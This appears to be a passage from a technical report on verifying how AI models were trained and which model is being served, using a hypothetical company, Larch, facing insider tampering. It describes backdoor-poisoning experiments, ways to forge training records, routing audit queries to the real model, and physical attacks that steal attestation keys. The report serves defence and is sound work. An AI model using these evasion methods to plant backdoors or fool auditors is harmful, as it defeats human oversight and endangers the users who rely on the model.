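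This reasoning applies less well to an insider. A thief has only the finished weights and wants to produce a convincing training history with less computation than training took. A research engineer at Larch already has the real history, and if she adds a few poisoned documents to a batch, the weights may change no more than usual.

### Attacks on proof-of-learning

The scheme was also weak against thieves. An early attack by other researchers worked only if the attacker could choose the interval between checkpoints, which the verifier should set. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) then presented two attacks that worked without control of the interval and took far less computation than training.

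One attack exploited the fixed tolerance by forging checkpoints so close together that every change between them was smaller than the difference the verifier allowed. Even a verifier who repeated every step accepted the forgery, although no training had taken place.

The other attack exploited the rule for choosing which updates to check. The forged record contained five large, genuine updates in each pass through the data, and the rest were invented. A verifier who repeated the five largest updates always chose the genuine ones.

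Fang and colleagues found that making the tolerance proportional to the size of the update stopped all the known attacks. They couldn't prove that this would stop new ones, and concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed an attack-resistant version as a goal for future research.

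### Verifying the training data

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a system governments could use to enforce rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep enough records to show inspectors which run had produced it. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect enough chips for a large run.

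Snapshots could expose a run that a company left out of its records, which no check of declared steps can do. But the design is meant for runs on large numbers of chips. An engineer at Larch who fine-tuned a model for an hour on a few machines might finish before any of those machines saved a snapshot.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to establish which data a developer had used to train a model. Proof-of-learning considers only cheats who use less compute than the original training run. Choi and colleagues also wanted to catch cheats willing to use more, which is a more realistic assumption about a dishonest company. In their method, the developer gives a verifier its data, code and checkpoints, and trusts the verifier to keep them secret.

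The main test relies on a model's tendency to briefly memorise what it has just seen. In experiments with the small language models GPT-2 and Pythia, performance on a document usually improved most at the first checkpoint after training on it. The verifier can therefore test whether a checkpoint came from training on the documents the developer lists for that part of the run.

Suppose Larch claims to have trained on 10,000 documents between two checkpoints. The verifier measures how much the model improved on a sample of them, and on other documents that it was not trained on. She finds the level of improvement that 10% of those other documents fall below. If Larch used all the documents it listed, few of the sampled ones should fall below that level. If 2% of them do, she divides 2% by 10% and estimates that Larch skipped at most about 20% of the listed documents.

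A developer could also look for a different dataset that produces the same final weights. Choi and colleagues make this harder by having the developer commit in advance to the order of the data and to the seed, a number used to generate all the random numbers in training. If the auditor helps choose the seed, planting a backdoor through the random numbers also becomes harder.

These tests detected all the published attacks on proof-of-learning that could work at scale, and added as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. Choi and colleagues describe the tests as an initial proposal and do not claim that they are provably secure.

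They also admit that a verifier who does much less work than the original training will almost certainly miss a change to a few documents. This is a serious weakness against poisoning, because 250 documents can be enough. If an engineer trains on every document in Larch's list and secretly adds 250 more, the memorisation test should find nothing wrong, because the model did learn from the listed documents.

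### Proof-of-Training-Steps

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, designed Proof-of-Training-Steps, which an auditor uses during training to check for this kind of insider. The auditor could be a team supervisor, and the person she checks could be a developer who secretly poisons the data.

The developer and the auditor start from the same weights. The developer trains for one step, then reports the new weights, the batch of data and the settings. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal activity into a score for each possible next word. She measures the distance between her version of that layer and the developer's, and rejects the step if the distance is larger than repeating an honestly reported step normally produces.

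She can skip updating the earlier layers because training calculates all the updates in a step from the same starting weights. If the developer used the batch he reported, her last layer should match his apart from small numerical differences. After several steps this no longer holds, because his earlier layers have changed and hers have not.

Seddik and colleagues tested the scheme by fine-tuning four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and planting two kinds of backdoor in them. One made the model refuse ordinary requests that contained a trigger, and the other made it obey harmful requests. The table shows how well the refusal backdoor worked and how much poisoned data a batch had to contain before the last-layer check showed a marked difference.

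| Model | Triggered requests refused, 10% poison | Triggered requests refused, 25% poison | Poison needed for a marked difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 56.4% | 88.1% | 50% |
| Falcon3-1B | 42.7% | 69.8% | About 10% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.7% | 69.3% | About 10% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.5% | 84.1% | About 10% |

The refusal rates varied a lot between repeated runs, especially with 10% poison. The harmful-request backdoor was harder to plant. With 10% poison, it worked less than 20% of the time on every model.

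Llama is the worrying exception, because a developer who poisoned a quarter of each batch could plant a strong refusal backdoor in it before the check of the last layer showed a clear difference. The backdoored Llama also refused 32% of requests without the trigger, so ordinary testing would probably reveal a problem. With 10% poison, it refused only 7.7% of such requests, which is easier to overlook.

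The auditor can improve her chances of detecting poisoning by repeating more layers. Seddik and colleagues added one, three and five layers before the last one, and found that even a few helped, including on Llama. Each extra layer takes more computing time.

At best, the check was about three times as fast as the training step. If the same ratio held for a run that cost Larch $100 million, checking every step would add at least $33 million, so Larch would probably check only some of them.

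Seddik and colleagues also tested a developer who reported one training step but secretly ran up to three more on poisoned data. The check detected this every time. Hidden steps were easier to detect than poisoning in the reported step, because the extra training moved the weights further. With three hidden steps, the difference was more than three times as large as for a single poisoned step.

The auditor can't save time by waiting to check several steps at once. When Seddik and colleagues tried this with Llama on runs of up to four steps, detection got worse as the number of steps grew, because errors accumulated while the auditor's earlier layers stayed fixed.

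The auditor needs the same hardware as the developer. The scheme also doesn't suit LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that takes little compute because it adds small sets of new weights, and that leaves the last layer unchanged. Nobody has yet shown that the scheme works on larger models, in pre-training, or in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error.

The small amount of poison is another reason for caution. If Larch trains on 1,000 documents at a time and one is poisoned, the poisoned share is 0.1%, a hundredth of the lowest rate that Seddik and colleagues tested. The difference this makes might be too small to distinguish from ordinary numerical noise.

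### How many steps to check

Suppose a training run has 100,000 steps and Larch's auditor checks a random 1% of them. If an insider altered one step, the auditor has a 1% chance of choosing it. If the insider altered n steps, the chance of choosing at least one is about

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Random checks have a 26% chance of finding tampering that alters 30 steps, and about a 95% chance if it alters 300. They are therefore good at finding tampering that continues through much of a run, but poor at finding a brief change.

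The formula assumes the auditor recognises every altered step she checks. If she recognises only half of them, her chance of catching at least one of 300 altered steps falls to about 78%.

If an insider spreads 250 poisoned documents over 250 training steps, one per step, the auditor has a 92% chance of checking at least one of those steps but may not notice a single poisoned document in it. Putting 25 documents in each of ten steps lowers that chance to 10%, but makes the poison easier to see in any step the auditor does check. The insider also has to make sure that the backdoor still works when the documents are bunched together.

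As with log entries, the developer must not know in advance which steps the auditor will check. He could commit to the batch and the new weights after every step, and the auditor could then announce whether she will check that step. He would need to keep only the most recent weights, instead of using an enormous amount of storage to keep every version.

Random checks help least with fine-tuning. If Larch fine-tunes its assistant on 50,000 conversations, 100 at a time, the run has only 500 steps, and an auditor who checks 1% of the steps checks five. If an insider altered 20 steps, the auditor has about a 19% chance of checking at least one of them.

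But repeating a short run takes little compute. If each step used as much compute as one in the 100,000-step run, repeating all 500 would take 0.5% of the long run's compute. Larch could therefore check every fine-tuning step and a random sample of pre-training steps.

An insider might instead do some fine-tuning without recording it. If she does this after the last recorded step, the hash of the released weights won't match the hash of the final checkpoint. If she does it between two checkpoints in the middle of a run, the auditor has to repeat that segment to detect it. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the 100,000-step run has 100 segments, so repeating one at random gives a 1% chance of choosing the right one. Even then, a small change might fall within the tolerance the auditor has to allow for 1,000 steps.

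### Making repeated runs match exactly

The auditor would not need a tolerance if she could reproduce Larch's numbers exactly. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh address the differences between machines that can prevent this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). This kind of verification is called optimistic because people accept a result unless an auditor who has repeated the training challenges it.

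Calculating with extra digits and then rounding can remove numerical differences between machines. If one machine gets 0.1234561 and another gets 0.1234563, both round to 0.12346. This fails near a rounding boundary, where 0.1234549 rounds down to 0.12345 and 0.1234551 rounds up to 0.12346. The trainer can record which way it rounded such numbers so that the auditor can do the same. The auditor should follow the record only when her own number is close to the boundary, since a dishonest trainer could otherwise use the record to alter the results.

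If training can be repeated exactly, the auditor can compare hashes instead of measuring distances, and one poisoned document in a batch of 1,000 would change the hash. She could also find the altered step quickly. If her final weights differ from Larch's, she compares the hashes from halfway through the run. If those match, the first difference is in the second half, and if not, it is in the first. She then repeats the comparison within that half. For 100,000 steps, she needs at most 17 comparisons to find where the two runs first diverge, provided that both sides recorded a hash at every step.

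Checking a model by reproducing its training requires a second training run. Choi and colleagues point out that a government repeating every run in full would need as much computing power for audits as all the AI developers combined. An auditor could save money by exactly repeating only selected segments, but could then miss tampering in the others. Banerjee and Aarne consider reproducible training a promising way to protect the integrity of models and call for more research on it.

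### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could give an outsider much stronger evidence without showing her Larch's data or weights. Larch would commit to its data, code, random numbers and final weights, then prove that running the code on the data had produced those weights. The proof would cover every step, so changing any step would make it fail.

To produce such a proof, a program translates the calculation into a huge set of equations and proves that Larch knows numbers that satisfy all of them. The verifier can check this with far less work than repeating the calculation. Producing the proof is difficult for Larch because the equations have to account for every operation in the training run. By the usual estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with 5 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens takes about 3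 × 10²⁷ operations.

Fang and colleagues explain that training is hard to express in a form that suits efficient proofs. Choi and colleagues judged in 2023 that such cryptographic methods were "impractically slow", so they turned to tests without a mathematical guarantee. For example, if producing a proof took 1,000 times as much computing as the training itself, a one-month training run would take about 83 years to prove on the same machines.

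A short fine-tuning run would need far fewer equations, so proofs may become practical for fine-tuning first. Larch would still need other evidence about the model it started from, because a proof of honest fine-tuning wouldn't rule out a backdoor that was already in that model.

### Signed training records

Larch could avoid repeating the training by having someone else run it and sign a record of what happened. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype of such a service. An engineer uploads a dataset, a model and the training settings, but cannot log in to the training machines or run her own programs there. The service trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a record that links them. Anyone with the service's public key can later check whether a file matches the record.

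The record took about 0.4 seconds to produce, however long the training lasted. This added less than 0.2% to the running time of the longest jobs, which took nearly four minutes. These were small jobs on a single computer, but hashing and signing should still take little time compared with training a large model.

The prototype detected unauthorised changes to every kind of file it recorded. An engineer at Larch also couldn't train on one dataset and claim to have used another, because the service hashes the dataset it uses.

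These guarantees depend on whoever runs the service. The prototype signs everything with one key, so an administrator who obtained it could sign a false record. An attacker who broke out of the restricted training environment could also interfere with the process. If Larch ran the service itself, its chief executive could order the staff to sign whatever he wanted. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest storing the keys in special hardware and giving each organisation control of its own. An independent operator would matter more than these measures to an outsider who doubts Larch.

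The service is also too restrictive for Larch's research. It supports only a few kinds of training, all much simpler than building a language model, and its operators must approve any new method before engineers can use it. If the operators let engineers run any program, someone could use one to falsify the record.

Some other systems use hardware to reduce the need to trust an operator. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe one called AICert, which uses a security chip to link the training settings, the hashes of the data and the final weights. It works only for fine-tuning in a fixed software environment and gives little detail about what happens during the run. These systems also depend on secure hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract information from protected parts of processors.

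### When the declared data are poisoned

All these methods check whether the training matched its description. Like a commitment, they can succeed even if someone has already poisoned the data. An auditor who repeats the training on the same poisoned documents will get the same backdoored weights, and a zero-knowledge proof of that training would also pass verification. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that their service does not detect poisoned data that is in a valid format.

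The same problem can occur in Proof-of-Training-Steps. If the developer reports the poisoned batch instead of claiming to have used a clean one, the auditor's weights will match the developer's. The auditor therefore needs to check that each batch comes from a dataset that someone else has checked for poison and approved.

Verified training makes it harder to hide evidence of tampering afterwards. Suppose Larch's head of research removes 250 poisoned documents before giving the training data to an investigator. If Larch committed to the full dataset before training, the shortened version won't match the commitment. If Larch made no commitment, an exact repeat of the training run without those documents will produce different weights at the steps that used them. The investigator can then insist on seeing the missing data, although she still has to recognise which documents are poisoned.

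## Experiments on proving which model is being served

Even if Larch can prove how it trained its model, the bank sees only answers and can't tell which weights produced them. In the earlier example, an insider swapped the released weights for a backdoored copy on 20 March, and the bank found nothing wrong in its own checks. Researchers have tested four ways to give outsiders better evidence of which model is being served.

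| Method | What the checker needs | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model | That Larch treats the tester like any other customer |
| Repeating the calculation | The weights, the full prompt and a compact record of the original run | Whoever repeats the calculation |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the model and a proof for each answer | The mathematics and the checking program |
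| Trusted hardware | A statement signed by a chip and the hash of the approved software | The chip's maker and everyone who can touch the machine |

*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, concludes that current methods can probably prove which version of a model is running. It adds that developers have their own reason to want such proof, because it would protect deployed models from insiders.

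### Comparing answers

An outsider can compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model, without the provider's help. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to both and tested whether the two sets of answers followed the same distribution. Comparing single answers wouldn't work, because a language model normally picks each word partly at random.

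Their test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but one answer from each agree at only 9. The test statistic is

12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6,

and it should be close to zero if the service runs the same model. To judge whether 6 is large, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates, perhaps 1,000 times. If only three shuffles give 6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

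With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected watermarked or quantised models 77.4% of the time in the median case, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save money, and the test was much weaker against its mildest form. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the model was fine-tuned on code and tested on Wikipedia text. An insider who fine-tunes a model to plant a backdoor might therefore change its ordinary answers enough for the test to detect, although Gao and colleagues did not test backdoors.

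In summer 2024, three researchers tested whether 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers consistent with the weights Meta had published. Eleven did not, and some of these differed about as much as a different company's model would. Each audit cost less than $1. A flagged provider might have compressed the model or set up the software incorrectly, so the result did not prove dishonesty. One researcher had co-founded Together AI, a provider whose services all passed. The researchers disclosed this and said they had shared no results with any provider before publication.

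A provider who expects an audit can make the test much less effective. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that when a provider sent only 20% of requests to a compressed copy, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. On smaller models, the test usually missed the substitution even when every answer came from the compressed copy. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing. A provider could also recognise likely audit questions and send only those to the real model.

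An insider at Larch who wanted to deceive one bank would need to send only that bank's questions to the modified model. Auditors with other accounts would get genuine answers.

The bank also lacks a trusted copy of Larch's model. It could save answers from early March and compare them with later ones, but a difference would show only that something had changed, not whether Larch had authorised it. An auditor who had tested the committed weights could supply reference answers instead. But if many customers ran the test, some would still get false alarms, and differences in serving software could add more.

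Passing the test is also weak evidence that a provider is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to three unofficial resellers of access to commercial models, warns that a pass does not guarantee that a provider serves the model it advertises, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

### Repeating the calculation

An auditor who has the weights can check an answer by running the model on the same input, but she can't expect an exact match. Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to two small models with the randomness turned off, and the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own machines. As in training, computers differ in how they round numbers, and a rounding difference that changes one token can change all the tokens after it.

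*TOPLOC* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing the model's internal activity. While the model writes an answer, the provider saves a fingerprint of that activity, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for an answer of 1,000 tokens. The fingerprint is a locality-sensitive hash, so similar activity gives similar fingerprints, whereas an ordinary hash would change completely after one rounding difference. The auditor computes her own fingerprint and accepts the answer if it is close enough to the provider's.

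Checking is faster than writing, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text in a single pass. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model partly on computers it did not control, and reports checks up to 100 times as fast as the original work. The project can save more time by checking random batches. Contributors don't know which ones it will check, and they receive rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work.

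A dishonest provider could use a backdoored model to write an answer, then run the approved model over the text to produce valid fingerprints. The auditor must therefore also check that the approved model would have chosen those tokens. INTELLECT-2 includes checks of both the computation and the sampling.

In its reported tests, *TOPLOC* detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. But these are mostly changes a provider might make to cut costs. A copy that an insider had fine-tuned for a few steps might differ much less from the original, so it might pass a check that is loose enough to allow for ordinary rounding differences.

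Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of closed models can't use such methods, because they don't have the weights, the full context or the random seed. This also applies to *DiFR* (2025), a newer method designed to cope with numerical differences. At Larch, an outside auditor could work on the company's premises, check the hash of the weights against the published commitment and regenerate a sample of the bank's answers. The bank would have to trust the auditor and let her read its questions.

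*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a way for customers to check answers without having the weights. The provider commits to all the intermediate numbers in the calculation and reveals only those along a path through the network. The customer checks these against a commitment to the model. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to make the commitment, and the customer took about 12 milliseconds to check a 1.7-megabyte proof. In exchange for this speed, the method assumes that a different model's internal numbers will be distinguishable from the right ones. The support for this assumption is experimental, whereas zero-knowledge proofs rely on standard cryptography.

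### Proving the calculation

With a zero-knowledge proof, Larch would publish a commitment to its weights and attach a proof to each answer. The bank could then verify that the committed weights produced the answer from its question, without seeing the weights or relying on an auditor. As with proofs of training, a program turns each arithmetic step into equations, but one answer involves far fewer steps than a training run.

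Until recently, even this was too slow for large models. According to *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024), a system called zkLLM needed about 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a different system, running without a graphics processor, needed almost nine minutes to prove 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026), Pal, Zahran and colleagues still considered such proofs infeasible for large models.

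Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic and several partners built one of them, FlashProve (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents the other and compares the two.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters |
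| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one graphics processor | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Computing time, compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor core | About 21 seconds | About 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
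| Covers the random choice of tokens | No | Yes |

The computing ratios are not directly comparable because Anthropic measured FlashProve against ordinary serving software, while Solberg measured Sable against his own program for running the same whole-number version of the model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) includes a better measure of progress. By Anthropic's account, an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, while FlashProve averages about nine seconds.

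Suppose Larch served a billion tokens a day from a model like Maverick. At FlashProve's speed, proving all of them would occupy about 105 graphics processors, while proving a random 1% would take one or two. Larch's actual model has trillions of parameters, so proving its output would probably take many more processors.

The bank could choose which answers to check after receiving them, when Larch could no longer replace them. Larch could not prove any answer that came from the swapped model, so the bank would have to count a missing proof as a failed check. As with random checks of training steps, checking 1% of answers would probably expose a swap that affected hundreds of them but could easily miss one that affected only a few.

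Sable doesn't hide the weights, so it mainly suits open models and auditors who are allowed to see them. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. If Larch answered a million questions a day and proved every answer, it would reach that number in about half an hour.

Forging a proof should be practically impossible if the programs work correctly. Solberg calculates that a cheat has about a 1 in 10³¹ chance of getting past any one round of the proof. Software errors are a more realistic concern. FlashProve uses the proof assistant Lean to prove that its protocol is secure, but warns that the paper, the Lean version and the program people run may not match exactly. Anthropic also warns that the time needed to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights.

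### Whole-number models and missing tokens

FlashProve and Sable prove the calculation of a converted model, rather than the one AI companies normally run. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, but the proofs require exact whole numbers, so both systems first convert the model to use them. The converted model behaves slightly differently. For Qwen2.5-32B, the top choice for the next token in Sable's version matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. On two related models, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the original.

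Small differences add up over a long answer. Solberg reports that FlashProve's whole-number model chose a different token from the original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts. If those differences were independent, a 100-token answer would match at every position less than once in 1,000 attempts. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position.

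Larch would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to prove its answers this way, and its evaluators would have to test that version too. If they tested only the ordinary model, the bank would have proof that the answers it received came from a model nobody had evaluated.

A valid proof may also cover only part of an answer. By default, FlashProve checks one token per request, so the check could still succeed if an insider altered a sentence elsewhere in the answer. An optional setting checks every token but allows some deviation from the model's first choice. Solberg notes that FlashProve would also accept an answer that someone had cut short, whereas Sable proves the whole answer and the rule for ending it. Anthropic calls its code an unmaintained research prototype and has not announced plans to use it in its commercial services.

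Song's system, FlashProve-Next, is designed to work with the model a company serves. The provider runs its usual software, commits to a record of the calculation, and proves randomly selected parts of it within a tolerance for rounding. One such proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, so the method is far from ready for Larch.

Song, an independent researcher, mainly wants to stop providers from saving money by using a cheaper model. By default, his guarantee allows just under half of the computation or the tokens to be wrong. Providers can choose a stricter limit, but a 10% limit makes proofs require about 6.6 times the resources. He explicitly excludes small changes to the output. This is a serious gap for insider tampering, because one false sentence in a bank's risk report could matter more than a cheaper model.

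### Attestation

A trusted execution environment adds much less overhead. It is a part of a processor meant to hide its contents even from the machine's administrator. The processor can also sign a statement about the software it is running, a process called attestation. At Larch, this could work as follows.

1. As the machine starts, each program hashes the next one before running it. The last program hashes the model's weights. The processor stores these hashes, called measurements.
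2. The bank sends the machine a new random number. The processor signs the number and the measurements with a secret key built into the chip. The number prevents Larch from reusing an old statement.
3. The bank checks a certificate from the chip's maker, which confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The bank compares the measurements with the hashes Larch published for the approved release.
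5. The bank encrypts its question with a public key included in the signed statement, so that only the attested machine can read it. Without this step, Larch could show a statement from one machine and answer from another.

If the insider swapped the weights on 20 March and the machine then reloaded them, the bank would see a mismatch at step 4, provided the measurements include the weights. Cai and colleagues also recommend using open-source serving software, because outsiders learn little from a matching hash if none of them has read the program it identifies.

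Cai and colleagues tested protection on an H100 graphics processor running a model with 8 billion parameters. It reduced the number of tokens per second by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one, and the first token took 9% to 16% longer to arrive. A busy service would lose only about 3% of its throughput, whereas proofs need 40 to 90 times as much computing.

Some companies already use attestation. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a design by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs in which a machine receives the keys to decrypt data only if its measurements match the approved ones. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents this work as a way to protect model weights and users' data. The same check could help against tampering, because an altered serving program would not receive the keys. Apple and others go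 further and let outsiders check what their servers run.

Attestation replaces trust in Larch with trust in the chip's maker. As Song points out, the bank then depends on the maker's master keys, on the chip's built-in software, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side effects such as timing. The bank also depends on whoever has physical access to the machine.

### Physical attacks

A processor encrypts protected data before sending it to the memory modules. In 2025, researchers published three attacks on this arrangement. All three require someone to install a small device, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot.

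| Attack | Approximate equipment cost | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | $50 | The secrecy of protected memory |
| WireTap | Less than $1,000 | The secrecy of an Intel chip's signing key, and so the reliability of its attestations |
| TEE.fail | Less than $1,000 | The same guarantee on newer machines with Intel and AMD processors |

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way current chips encrypt memory. If a chip writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is identical, so an observer can recognise a repeated value without the encryption key. Intel's older protection for consumer processors resisted such attacks because the encryption changed with every write.

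A software update can't remove this weakness. *TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, says that current designs still have it and that the makers would have to change the encryption hardware inside the processor to fix it. Larch would have to replace its machines once processors without the weakness were available.

Researchers had known for years that the connection to memory was exposed. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) showed that an interposer could reveal which memory addresses a protected program used, although the data stayed encrypted. According to *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021), those addresses were enough to recover English words that users had looked up in a protected dictionary. The 2025 attacks were more damaging because they exposed secrets in the data itself.

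Intel and AMD responded to the attacks by saying that their protection does not cover physical access. noze reports that the stated protection for Nvidia's H100 also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. But the 2019 work describes the standard security model for Intel's SGX as trusting only the processor and the protected program, which means the model includes an attacker who taps the connection to memory. A customer who relied on that description would have expected more protection than the makers now promise.

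A stolen signing key is especially serious for attestation. With a key from one genuine chip, a dishonest operator could sign a statement that the approved software was running while a different, unprotected machine answered the bank's questions. The bank would find a valid certificate and the right measurements. TEE.fail reported that stolen keys could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors.

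### Who holds the machines

Larch runs its own data centre, so its staff have physical access of a kind that these designs are not built to withstand. The hardware still protects against an engineer who can log in remotely but cannot enter the server room. It protects much less well against an administrator who repairs the machines, or against a company that orders its staff to modify them.

Larch could give another company custody of the hardware today by renting machines in a cloud provider's data centre. *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres are more resistant to physical attacks, and a cloud provider's guards would not work for Larch. To install an interposer, Larch would need help from the provider's staff or a way past its security. The bank would have to trust the provider instead, and a provider that owned shares in Larch would be a poor choice.

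The bank would also need to know that the chip signing the statement was in that building. The maker's certificate normally confirms only that the chip is genuine, so a statement signed with a key stolen from a chip elsewhere would pass. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation also endorse its own machines. If the cloud provider kept a list of its chips, the bank could reject statements from any others. Both the list and the building would then have to be secure.

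Another option is a tamper-evident enclosure, a sealed case that shows whether someone has opened it. Some also erase the secret keys inside when sensors detect a break-in. Banks have long used small devices of this kind to protect their keys. AI servers are harder to seal because they produce a lot of heat and need frequent repairs. An outsider would also have to inspect the seals. Nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested much of the equipment researchers have proposed for guarding AI chips.

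*SecDDR* (2022) proposes memory modules that prove their identity to the processor and add a check to the data they exchange with it, which would make interference easier to detect. Larch would need compatible processors and modules, and the proposal is a research design, not a product it can buy.

Larch could also use machines with chips from two makers and have both attest to the same release. Someone who wanted to forge the evidence would then have to defeat both kinds of chip. This helps less if the chips share a weakness, as the TEE.fail results show for Intel and AMD, just as a second approver helps less if both approvers answer to the same manager. Larch could also compare the machines' answers, but rounding differences would cause some mismatches even when both machines run the correct release.

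Occasional zero-knowledge proofs could make up for some of these weaknesses. Larch could attest to every answer, with an overhead of a few per cent, and let the bank demand proofs for a few answers chosen at random. A stolen signing key would not help Larch produce those proofs. However, the bank would have to wait for proof systems that can handle Larch's model and its longer conversations.

### The right model with a different prompt

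An insider could leave the weights alone and add a sentence to the system prompt that favours one supplier. Evidence that the right weights produced an answer would not reveal this change, so each method has to cover the prompt separately.

Comparing answers may reveal a large change in the prompt, but the bank could not tell whether the prompt or the weights had changed. An auditor who repeats the calculation can detect a sentence added to the prompt if she has the approved version. If the insider also controls the copy she receives, her result will match and she will miss the change. *TOPLOC* included altered prompts in its tests.

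A zero-knowledge proof covers the model's whole input, including any system prompt. If Larch keeps the prompt secret, the bank needs evidence that it is the approved one. In Song's design, Larch would commit to the hidden prompt along with the weights, so it could not change the prompt without publishing a new commitment.

With attestation, Larch can include the prompt in the measurements, but it has to do so deliberately. If the serving program reads the prompt from an ordinary database, an insider can edit it there without changing any of the measurements. Instead of measuring the prompt, Larch could have the measured program reject any prompt that lacks the required signatures. Product staff could then make approved changes without rebuilding the software.

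If Larch also published the measured prompt, the bank could read the instructions and confirm that the machine was using them. xAI published Grok's prompts, but users could not confirm that Grok was using them. Search results, uploaded documents and earlier messages vary between conversations, so Larch could not publish their hashes in advance. To check whether someone had altered these inputs, the bank would need a record of everything the model received with its question.

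## Signing and transparency logs in real use

Websites have used transparency logs since 2013 and offer the longest record of how the logs work in practice. More recently, AI companies have begun signing downloadable models and publishing hashes of the software that serves their models.

### Certificates for websites

When a customer visits a bank's website, her browser has to confirm that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities sign certificates that link a website's name to its key. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and any of them can issue one for almost any site. A single careless or dishonest authority can therefore help an attacker impersonate a bank that has never used that authority.

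In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and used it to issue malicious certificates. The reference article *Certificate Transparency* traces the idea of logging every certificate to this breach. According to the Certificate Transparency project's website, Google launched the first log in March 2013, and the certificate authority DigiCert launched the first log outside Google that September.

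A certificate authority sends each new certificate to a log, whose operator returns a signed promise to add it within a set time, usually a day. The website then shows browsers this promise along with the certificate. Chrome first required logging for extended-validation certificates, which involve stricter identity checks, issued after 1 January 2015. Each had to be in one of Google's logs and one other log. A certificate that broke this rule lost only the special mark that Chrome gave such sites. In 2018 Chrome began to reject any new certificate from a public authority that came without evidence of logging.

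### How the logs exposed Symantec

In 2015 Google's log monitor found a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. The security company Symantec, then a large certificate authority, had issued it as a test. Symantec investigated and admitted issuing 23 test certificates for five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera, without their knowledge.

This count was far too low. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google staff found several more questionable certificates in a few minutes, using only the logs. SSLMate, a company that sells certificates and monitors logs, puts the total at over 100 test certificates for 76 domains over several years. Symantec had issued another 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google then required Symantec to log all its certificates.

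The logs let an outsider check Symantec's account of what had gone wrong, though they did not stop the company from issuing the certificates. Nobody outside xAI had a similar record to check when xAI explained the changes to Grok's prompt. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that Symantec should have kept its testing clearly separate from its real signing process. That separation of duties might have prevented the problem the logs exposed.

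Chrome's rule gave authorities a reason to log their certificates, because customers would not want to pay for one that browsers treated as inferior or rejected. Google had a strong reason to read the logs, since someone could have used the certificate to impersonate it. Google could also recognise the problem easily, because the certificate contained its name and it knew it had not asked for one.

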